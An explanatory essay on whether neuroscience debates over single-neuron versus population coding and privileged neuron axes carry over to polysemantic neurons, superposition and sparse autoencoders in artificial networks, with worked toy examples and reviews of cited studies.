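# Whether neuroscience debates about neural coding apply to polysemantic neurons in artificial networks

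## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and what it means for an idea to transfer

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of neurons relates to what an animal perceives, remembers and does. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether each neuron represents one thing or whether only the joint activity of many neurons represents anything. There is a similar argument about artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, hoped to understand a network one neuron at a time, but found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. They call these neurons polysemantic, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings.

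Interpretability researchers have borrowed freely from neuroscience's vocabulary for cells with mixed responses, and neuroscientists have recently fitted a tool from interpretability to brain recordings. But a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that a theory of one system applies to the other. Two systems can produce similar-looking neurons for different reasons, so a theory that explains one may be irrelevant to the other.

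### Two kinds of neuron

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Some authors use "activation" for the total before the ReLU, as does the worked example below.

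A layer with d neurons produces d activations for each input. These activations form a vector in a d-dimensional space, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A direction can therefore track a property of the input even when no single neuron does.

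A biological neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells. A given cell's spikes look much alike, so experimenters often just count them, and the number per second is the firing rate. The count varies even when the stimulus stays the same. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) work with visual cortex cells whose spike counts have a variance equal to their mean, so a cell averaging nine spikes per presentation has a standard deviation of three. By contrast, an artificial network in ordinary use gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input.

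Tuning is the way a neuron's response varies with a stimulus or task variable, and a tuning curve plots the neuron's average firing rate against that variable. In the classic example, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that many neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex change their firing with the orientation of an edge. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that a bell-shaped curve like this one is ambiguous, because a cell that prefers vertical edges fires equally for edges tilted 20 degrees to the left or right. A second cell with a different preference resolves the ambiguity. The paper treats the responses of n neurons as a point in n-dimensional space, which is also how the activation vector of a layer in an artificial network can be described. This description applies whether the coordinates come from averaged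 spike counts or from a matrix multiplication, so it is convenient for comparing the two systems but cannot by itself explain why the points lie where they do.

Researchers in both fields tend to name a neuron after whatever excites it most, but Butts and Goldman show that this is risky. For a model neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay about 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus causes a large change in firing. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak.

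### The neuron for cats and cars

A polysemantic neuron responds to several inputs that seem unrelated to a human observer. The term describes an observation without implying a cause, and the observation is partly subjective because the observer decides what counts as unrelated. The historical example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-classification network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization, which optimises an image to raise one neuron's activation, produces images with the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This is evidence against the unit responding to some subtle feature that all three share.

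Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret in practice. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can examine one at a time.

Elsewhere in InceptionV1, the same researchers found a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing cannot be due to a failure to tell them apart, which makes this case more informative than 4e:55. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. Later layers can still recover which one is present as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

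The things that share neurons are called features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a car" or "is written in French", and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. This definition is not firm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature and leaned towards one, but did not commit to it.

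### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons, by giving features directions that overlap. In symbols,

h = Wf

where f lists the values of the features, h lists the activations of the neurons, and W has one column for each feature. Column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. When W has more columns than rows, the columns cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and some must overlap.

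The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these vectors to squeeze red, green and blue into a plane. To read feature i back, take the dot product of wᵢ with h. Since the directions have length 1, this gives

readout i = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the desired value. The remaining terms are interference, the error caused by other active features whose directions overlap with that of the feature being read. Here every overlap wᵢ · wⱼ equals −1/2. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

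| Active features (value 1) | h | Raw readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, interference makes the other two readouts −0.5 each, and the threshold sets them to zero. Two neurons can therefore represent any one of the three features exactly, provided the other two are inactive. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readout still identifies the right pair, but each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Recovery is worse when the values are unequal. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.4, the raw readouts are 0.8 and −0.1, and the threshold removes feature 2 altogether.

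These errors come partly from the readout and partly from the code. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that if at most two of the three features are ever active, h fixes their values uniquely, so a better decoder could recover 1 and 1 from (0.5, 0.87). When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe of the same triangle, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no decoder can separate those two cases. Their survey therefore adopts a definition of superposition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

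The first neuron's activation is f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2. It rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so it responds to all three even though feature 1's direction lies exactly along the neuron's axis. An experimenter who recorded only this neuron would correctly classify it as polysemantic, but each feature still has a definite direction.

Superposition causes less interference when features are sparse, because sparse features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, about 13.5 percent of inputs contain exactly one feature, which the threshold handles perfectly, and only 0.7 percent contain two or three. If each is present on 50 percent of inputs, half of all inputs contain two or three.

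Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 neurons and then reconstruct them, minimising squared error weighted by each feature's importance. When the features were dense (usually present), the network kept the five most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU on its output kept only the top five at every level of sparsity. The result is clear partly because the experimenters built the features and so knew what to look for. They said it was very unclear how far it generalises to real networks.

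In a real network, nobody knows W. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to estimate the feature directions from recorded activations alone. It takes an activation vector h, computes a much longer list of coefficients z = ReLU(Uh + b), most of which should be zero, and rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + c. In the original recipe, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises lack of sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D form a learned dictionary of directions, and the entries of z are the SAE's latents. A successful SAE trained on points from the triangle above, most of which lie on three rays, would recover those rays. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because it remains to be shown that the two match. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.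 One SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, but neither figure is a count of the model's features.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recounts that older discussions distinguished local coding, in which each concept has one neuron, from distributed coding, in which each concept is a pattern across several neurons. Three terms are more useful than these two. A local code gives each item its own neuron. A sparse code represents each item by a few active neurons out of many. A dense code represents each item by a pattern in which a large share of the neurons may be active.

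*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the differences with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons. A code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs eight, two of which are active for each object. A dense code needs four, because four binary digits can label sixteen objects. But using fewer neurons limits what a later neuron can pick out by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. It can pick out any set of objects from the local code, such as black circles and white triangles, but it cannot pick out most colours or shapes from the dense code.

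"Sparse" has two meanings, which causes confusion between neuroscientists and interpretability researchers. Activity sparsity means that few neurons are active at a time, and feature sparsity means that few features are present at a time. In the triangle, features can be sparse when activity is not. When only feature 2 of the three features is present, both neurons are nonzero.

### Three ways for an idea to cross

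Saying that brains "do the same thing" as networks can mean that the same phenomenon appears in both, that it has the same explanation in both, or that the same method of study works on both. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

Methods are the part of neuroscience that transfers most easily to artificial networks. To show that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues used tuning curves, collections of the images that excite a neuron most, and synthetic stimuli, which they describe as classic methods of visual neuroscience. When they rotated an image that excited one neuron, its response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. This procedure needs only a unit with a measurable response and a stimulus that the experimenter can vary, so it doesn't depend on why cortex contains orientation-tuned cells.

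Comparing observations across the two fields requires more care than it usually gets. Ivanitskiy and colleagues open with the human neuron famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and note that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow. The two women starred in the same television comedy, whereas the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to things that seem unrelated.

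An explanation transfers only if its causes are present in both systems. The superposition account of polysemantic neurons has a fairly definite list of causes: more useful features than neurons, features that rarely coincide, a nonlinear readout that can suppress small errors, and a training process that rewards keeping the extra features. The toy networks show that these conditions matter, since superposition disappeared when the features were made dense or the ReLU was removed. Applying the same account to a brain area requires evidence for each condition, which a recording of mixed responses does not provide. Shi and colleagues stress that even within a single artificial network, the cause of polysemantic responses cannot be inferred from the responses alone, because a rotation of the axes or an accident of initialisation can also produce them.

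The same requirement applies to explanations that start from the brain. Butts and Goldman remark that sensory systems commonly encode the same stimulus features with several neurons to reduce the effects of noise. That is a good reason for a brain to spread a signal over many cells, but it doesn't apply to a network whose activations repeat exactly from one run to the next and whose designers added no noise in training. A signal spread over many neurons in such a network needs another explanation.

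## The single neuron or the population as the unit of explanation

When many neurons share a signal, it is unclear whether an explanation of the system should describe each neuron and its connections, or describe the joint pattern of activity and treat the neurons as its components. Neuroscientists call these positions the neuron doctrine and the population doctrine. Between 2020 and 2023, interpretability researchers moved from something like the neuron doctrine to something like the population doctrine, although their later position has more in common with the neuron doctrine than their vocabulary suggests.

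### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The neuron doctrine began as the anatomical claim that the brain consists of separate cells rather than one continuous web of tissue. The functional version adds that the individual cell is the unit of representation, so one can state what its firing means. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe the historical doctrine as combining the two claims. But the anatomical claim does not support the functional one. An artificial network is built from discrete units, and the neuron for cats and cars is one of them, so being a discrete unit does not guarantee that a neuron represents only one thing.

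*Single Units and Sensation* (1972), by the physiologist Horace Barlow, is the classic statement of the functional doctrine. It sets out five "dogmas", which he himself called speculative. The first is that behaviour depends on the organised pattern of interactions between cells, so the cell is the right level to study. The second is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern of stimulation that makes it fire, and that development and experience match trigger features to redundant patterns in the input. The fourth is that perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for an event about as complex as those that words name. The fifth is that a high firing rate means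 high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

Economy limits how many neurons fire at once, but it doesn't guarantee that each of them has only one meaning, so this step in the argument is weaker than it looks.

Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from visual cortex were the doctrine's model case. They looked for the stimulus that drove each cell best and found that the cells' preferences formed an orderly map. Cells in the same column through the depth of the cortex preferred edges of the same orientation, and the preferred orientation shifted gradually between neighbouring columns. Hubel and Wiesel's "ice cube" model represents a patch of early visual cortex as a block divided one way by preferred orientation and the other way by preferred eye. Vaccari and colleagues credit this style of research with greatly expanding knowledge of many brain regions, but they also blame it for the assumption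 that any population must divide into categories of cells, each specialised for its own variable.

That assumption fit the motor cortex poorly. Some cells there seemed tuned to high-level properties of a movement, such as its trajectory or speed, and others to low-level ones, such as muscle force. Worse, the correlation between a cell's activity and the movement changed over time, so the cell had no single trigger feature.

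### The population doctrine

*Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), by Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham, argues that populations are the essential unit of computation, drawing on work in four areas (correlated variability, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial neural networks). In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (2021), Ebitz and Hayden set out the concepts this view relies on. They point out that the idea is old. Donald Hebb was writing about assemblies of cells in the 1940s, though the recording technology and the mathematics have changed since.

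The basic concept is the state space, the biological counterpart of activation space. Each point in it is the activity of the whole population at one moment. This concept can suggest measurements that a cell-by-cell analysis would miss. In inferotemporal cortex, a visual area involved in recognising objects, the direction of the population's activity vector indicates which object is in view, and its length predicts how well the object will be remembered. The length depends on every recorded neuron, including those that respond most strongly to other objects. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a researcher working on single neurons would have combined their activity in this way.

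The points usually occupy only part of the state space, because the activities of different neurons are correlated. The occupied part is called the manifold. To describe it compactly, researchers often use principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In a three-neuron example from Ebitz and Hayden, one direction accounted for 73 percent of the variance and two together accounted for 93 percent. "Manifold" can mean either every state that the full population could ever enter or only the states that an experimenter observed in some of its neurons during one task.

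A coding dimension is a direction in state space along which activity varies with something of interest, such as the animal's attention. Projecting the activity onto this direction gives a value for each trial, much as a dot product reads a feature from the triangle of overlapping directions. In the visual area V4, the value for attention predicted how accurately and quickly an animal would detect a subtle change on a single trial.

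The best argument against judging cells one at a time is that untuned neurons can contribute to coding dimensions. Suppose that neuron A fires on average 10 spikes for leftward motion and 12 for rightward motion, while neuron B averages 10 for both. An experimenter who tests each cell separately will discard B. Suppose also that a random fluctuation of several spikes raises or lowers both counts by the same amount on each trial. The fluctuation hides the two-spike difference in A, but subtracting B's count from A's removes it and always leaves 0 for left and 2 for right, so B is essential for reading the stimulus even though it carries no information about the stimulus on its own.

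A subspace generalises this to several directions. When monkeys saw two rewarded options one after the other, activity during the two periods occupied subspaces at right angles to each other. If the neurons encoded only the value of the current offer, the subspaces should have coincided, so the result suggests that the second offer was encoded by comparison with the first. Dynamics, the last concept, are the forces that move the state from one point to the next. In standard models of decision-making, the state settles into one of several stable states, called attractors, so a disturbance should matter more early in a decision than late. Experimenters found this pattern when they perturbed decision-making regions in rodents.

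All this makes a good case for studying populations, but a weaker one for treating the population as the *fundamental* unit. Ebitz and Hayden, though sympathetic to the population doctrine, insist that a new level of analysis does not require discarding the old ones. They also deny that a population-level result must be impossible to derive from single cells. The population description is justified if it yields a prediction that nobody had made from single cells.

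### What the single-cell view can still claim

The two sides of the dispute are also called Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian, after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, who showed how a whole network can store memories. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a session at the 2023 conference Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, contrasted the Sherringtonian focus on the actions of single neurons with the Hopfieldian focus on representational spaces. The speakers included David Barack and John Krakauer, whose 2021 article "Two views on the cognitive brain" had favoured the Hopfieldian side. A sensible Sherringtonian looks for explanations in particular cells with particular connections, and thinks these explain the trajectory through state space, but does not believe that one cell recognises a face. A Hopfieldian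 looks for explanations in the space itself and treats the wiring as an account of how that space comes about.

In early visual cortex, the single-neuron and population accounts hardly conflict. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* recounts that stimulus orientation is a circular variable, that the population's responses form a ring, and that the tuning curves of the single neurons determine how that ring sits in state space.

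The geometry of a population's responses doesn't determine how its individual neurons are tuned, which is the best reason to keep studying single cells. Take two task variables, colour c and shape s, each equal to 1 or −1. In one population, the first neuron's response is c and the second's is s. In another, the responses are (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2. The first population has a colour cell and a shape cell, whereas both neurons in the second respond to a mix of the two variables. But in both populations, the four combinations of colour and shape form a square with sides of length 2, so the distances between conditions and the variances found by PCA are the same. An analysis of this geometry alone therefore cannot detect whether distinct types of cell exist. The difference would matter if, for example, colour cells and shape cells sent their output to different areas.

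Whether real populations contain such types varies with the brain area. Vaccari and colleagues review studies of the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in decisions and movement. Recordings from mice and rats showed no clear classes of cells. In one human patient, however, separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, information about the side of the body and about whether the movement was imagined or attempted was scattered at random across the cells.

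Decoding a variable from neurons does not show that the brain uses it, a long-standing problem in single-cell work that population methods also face. Many regions carry information about the value of an option, but Ebitz and Hayden think this information is just as likely to be a by-product of the computations behind a choice. Adding neurons makes the problem worse in one respect, because it tends to increase the distance between the clusters of responses to two conditions. Decoding can then improve without showing anything new about how the brain uses the signal.

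Finally, the term "selective" is ambiguous. Vaccari and colleagues note that researchers might call a neuron that responds to position "selective", even though position has horizontal and vertical components, but call a neuron that responds to position and context "mixed". Some apparently selective neurons may also be mixed neurons that researchers haven't tested on enough variables. Both problems apply equally to calling an artificial neuron polysemantic.

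### From neurons to directions in interpretability

The early circuits work on InceptionV1 was broadly Sherringtonian. It looked for neurons with a meaning that could be stated, such as curve detectors, and then read the weights between them as a wiring diagram. The car detector whose signal passed into dog neurons was already a problem for this approach. Researchers were also already interested in directions, having long known that adding and subtracting word vectors could give meaningful results. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) gave a reason to expect that directions, in greater numbers than neurons, would be the better unit of explanation.

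The example of neurons A and B also applies to artificial networks, except that the interference to cancel comes from other features instead of noise. If A responds to features X and Y and B responds only to Y, a later neuron can recover X by subtracting a multiple of B's activity from A's. So a neuron that never responds to X can still be part of the direction from which the network reads X.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared the two units directly in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It had a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, with dictionaries from 512 to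 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Before the comparison, they excluded 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired extremely rarely.

One of the researchers then scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when an observer checks only the inputs that activate them most, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for latents scored 12, and the team regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable.

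Latents scored higher than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. In the second, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

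The gap in the human scores is too large to attribute to the single annotator's taste, even though he was an author of the study. A stronger objection is that the comparison favours latents by design. Training makes them fire rarely, and there are eight times as many of them as neurons, so each represents less and is easier to describe. The latents also don't capture everything in the layer. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit for predicting text. The largest dictionary kept 94.5 percent with one penalty setting.

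The ranking came from a one-layer model in 2023, so it does not show which unit is better for a current language model. Researchers in 2026 were again describing circuits in neuron coordinates, which suggests that neurons still have some use as units.

### Few dimensions or many directions

The turn to directions in interpretability only partly follows the population doctrine. Both fields stopped asking what each neuron means and started asking about weighted combinations of neurons, but they look for nearly opposite things. A population neuroscientist usually looks for a few dimensions that summarise many neurons. Bricken and colleagues looked for thousands of directions in a space of only 512 dimensions, one per neuron. A principal component can also be useful even if nobody can say what it represents, whereas researchers judge an SAE largely by whether a person can say what each latent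 responds to.

PCA and SAEs give different results on the triangle of three features in two neurons. If exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1, and the three are equally common, the activations are the three corners of the triangle. In PCA, each of two perpendicular directions accounts for half of the variance, and any other perpendicular pair would do just as well. PCA correctly shows that the data are two-dimensional, but it doesn't identify the three rays that a successful SAE would recover. PCA fits one flat subspace to all the points, while an SAE approximates each point using a few directions, which can change from one point to the next.

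Researchers also need care when applying tools for state-space geometry to latents. Ebitz and Hayden warn that redescribing activity along non-orthogonal axes distorts the relationships between neural states, and the overlapping directions in an SAE's dictionary are not orthogonal. In the triangle, the points for features 1 and 2 are about 1.73 apart in activation space but about 1.41 apart when written as lists of latents, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A similarity analysis can therefore give different results for activations and for latents.

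The contrast between the few dimensions found in brains and the many features found in language models comes partly from the experiments, so it doesn't show that the systems themselves differ in this way. If an experimenter presents eight conditions, the eight average responses can span at most seven dimensions around their mean, no matter how many neurons are recorded. Ebitz and Hayden observe that laboratory tasks are often low-dimensional, and that animals bring in variables the task doesn't call for, such as past choices and irrelevant movements. The SAE was trained on billions of activations from text on all kinds of subjects. Someone who recorded the same transformer on eight sentences would find a low-dimensional manifold there too.

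### Latents in place of neurons

A sharper criticism of SAEs is that they bring back the neuron doctrine, with latents in place of neurons. This is largely right as a description of the method. Barlow wanted as complete a representation as possible with the fewest active neurons, which is close to what an SAE's training objective rewards. He expected the active units to be a small selection from a very large number, each with a meaning about as complex as a word's, which fairly describes a good SAE dictionary. Even his fifth dogma has a counterpart, since Bricken and colleagues found that a latent's strong activations fitted its interpretation better than its weak ones.

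But Barlow was describing the units of the system itself, and an attempt to make an artificial network's own neurons fit that description failed. Bricken and colleagues trained models with very sparse activity, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

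This is a numerical version of the gap between Barlow's second and fourth dogmas. He could reasonably reply that he assumed very numerous neurons, and that one neuron for four features is far too few for a complete representation. But the functional doctrine would then depend on having enough neurons for the features.

Unlike cells, latents also have a number and identity that depend on the analyst's choice of dictionary size. With 512 latents, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more.

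Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. Some evidence suggests that the latents reflect more than the analyst's choices. A latent for DNA sequences closely matched one in a dictionary from another model, with a correlation of 0.92 between their activations. When the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new SAE, they found many latents for single tokens and the others were hard to interpret, so the text alone does not explain the richer structure in the trained model. When they held a latent at a high value, the model produced text that fitted the latent's interpretation, although the SAE was trained without information about the latents' effects on the output. These tests support the claim that the network uses the latents' directions, but they do not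 determine whether base64 is one feature or three.

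## Whether neuron axes are special in brains and in networks

Calling a neuron polysemantic, or assigning it a trigger feature, assumes that it makes sense to describe a single neuron's activity. This assumption fails if the network could compute the same thing with its activity rotated into other coordinates, because any single neuron's tuning would then be arbitrary and it would hardly matter how many meanings the neuron had. The neuron axes of activation space are privileged if something makes features tend to line up with them.

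### The rotation argument

Elhage and colleagues use word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, to illustrate the problem. One can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the model's output stays the same, but every coordinate now has different tuning. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of a word embedding to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out.

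The two populations that encode colour c and shape s are a simple example of this. A later neuron can receive c from either one. It uses the weights (1, 0) if the population has a colour cell and a shape cell, and (1/√2, 1/√2) if the responses are (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2.

This cancellation fails if a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If the totals arriving at two neurons are 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Mixing the totals first, in the same way as colour and shape, gives 0 and √2. Neither is negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Undoing the mixture then returns 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the two networks compute different functions.

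Researchers who compare networks often ignore the axes because the weights after a layer can compensate for any rotation of its output. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, object that this overlooks the nonlinearity, which acts along particular axes and might make them special. Although the next layer can compensate for a rotation, a layer of ReLU neurons usually could not produce the rotated output, because some of its values would be negative.

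A nonlinearity doesn't guarantee that features will line up with neurons. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars, for example, is in a network of ReLU neurons. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis (their term for privileged axes) as only the minimum condition for asking what a neuron means. Superposition can occur whether or not the axes are privileged, since it only requires more features than dimensions.

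### What could single out the neuron axes

A transformer contains both kinds of coordinates. Its attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Inside an MLP block, one matrix expands the incoming vector, a nonlinearity acts on the result entry by entry, and a second matrix compresses it. The MLP neurons are the entries after the nonlinearity, so their axes should be privileged. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on its entries, so the rotation argument should apply to it.

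Trained models do not quite behave this way. The LessWrong post *content based privilege transformer residual streams* recounts a 2023 finding by Nelson Elhage and others that a few residual-stream coordinates develop different statistics from the rest. They traced most of the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm, but did not claim it was the full explanation. Adam scales the update to each weight according to the recent size of that weight's own gradients. A rotated copy of a model would compute the same function, but Adam would train it differently from then on. Training may therefore make certain axes special even if the finished computation permits a rotation. Synapses also change individually, so something similar could happen in a brain, though this is only a conjecture.

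Another reason for privileged axes in brains is that firing rates cannot be negative. If two features have values z₁ and z₂ that are never negative, one cell can fire in proportion to z₁ and another in proportion to z₂, but no cell can fire in proportion to z₁ − z₂, which is sometimes negative. This rules out many rotations, but a cell can still fire in proportion to z₁ + z₂. A cell with a steady baseline rate can also signal one feature by firing more and another by firing less. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports something like this in V4, where cells that are not sparse respond in a graded, roughly linear way between their most and least exciting images.

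Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a stronger result in *Complete or Sparse* for networks that learn to classify. The best solution gives each neuron exactly one feature if the features are sparse and non-negative, there are as many neurons as features, and activity is non-negative and consumes energy. In simulations with ten random seeds per condition, all the networks recovered the features up to a linear mixture. Only those with a non-negative output and sparse, non-negative features then aligned single neurons with single features, and they did so slowly. Networks with a ReLU output but features drawn from a sphere kept their mixed neurons. Alignment therefore depends on the statistics of the features as well as on a non-negative output.

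The main limitation of this proof is that it assumes equal numbers of neurons and features. It explains why neurons might be highly selective in a system that has enough of them for all its features. It doesn't cover superposition, where features outnumber neurons, which is the case of most interest for polysemantic neurons.

The remaining reason is anatomical, because an axon carries the spikes of only one cell. If a target area needs colour, the population with a colour cell can supply it through one axon, while the mixed population needs two. If a random rotation mixed colour across a thousand cells, the target would need connections from nearly all of them. It could still recover colour by weighting its synapses, but this would take much more wiring. In an artificial network, multiplying by a full matrix usually takes about the same amount of computation whatever numbers are in it. The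 wiring explanation therefore doesn't transfer to ordinary artificial networks, even if their axes turn out to be privileged too.

### Matching neurons between systems

If neuron axes were arbitrary, two networks trained from different random weights might arrive at the same geometry, but their individual neurons would have no reason to match. Khosla and Williams call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Their rival convergent basis hypothesis is that networks arrive at similar tuning curves. Testing the two requires a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but changes if the axes rotate.

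For two networks of the same size, this is easy to define. Pair each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that the average correlation between partners, over a shared set of inputs, is as high as possible. Khosla and Williams extend this to networks of different sizes by letting a neuron divide itself among several partners:

score = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total pairing assigned to that pair. Each neuron in a network of N neurons receives a total share of 1/N, so none can be left out or used more than the others.

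The restriction on shares prevents a large enough network from looking similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, and X's neurons have nothing in common with Y's. Network Z has six neurons, three identical to X's and three identical to Y's. If each neuron in X or Y is matched to its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they are unrelated. The soft matching score for X and Z is only 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no good partner in X.

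Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's activations from the original axes to a random set, recomputing the score along the way. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotating them should make no systematic difference. The decline appeared in both early and late layers, and for image classifiers that differed in random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

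This is good evidence that the axes of these networks are not arbitrary, partly because the unrotated network is its own control. The rotation preserves all the distances between responses, so the fall in the score can't come from a change in geometry. But it shows only that neurons match above chance. The axes were similar but far from identical, and Khosla and Williams add that most hidden units have no meaning they can recognise. A neuron can have a reproducible tuning curve and still be polysemantic.

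Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the question to brains. They analysed several types of neural data from different brain systems, along with convolutional networks (the usual design for image classifiers) trained on natural stimuli. Axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that processed the same sense. They also report that the shared axes need fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring needed to connect to later areas and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The agreement between brains and networks matters most here, because the networks have no axons and so no wiring to save. Either the wiring argument is not the whole explanation for the brain, or two different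 causes favour similar axes.

A more direct test is to interfere with the axes during training. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with an extra loss term that pushed their axes either towards or away from those of a reference network. The aim is to find out whether privileged axes improve performance in networks whose nonlinearities rule out free rotation. Accuracy alone could not answer this, because a network pushed towards a trained reference also receives information about a good solution. The score for how well the axes match depends on the population's geometry as well as on single neurons, so lowering it could also damage the geometry. A better comparison would keep the geometry fixed and change only the axes.

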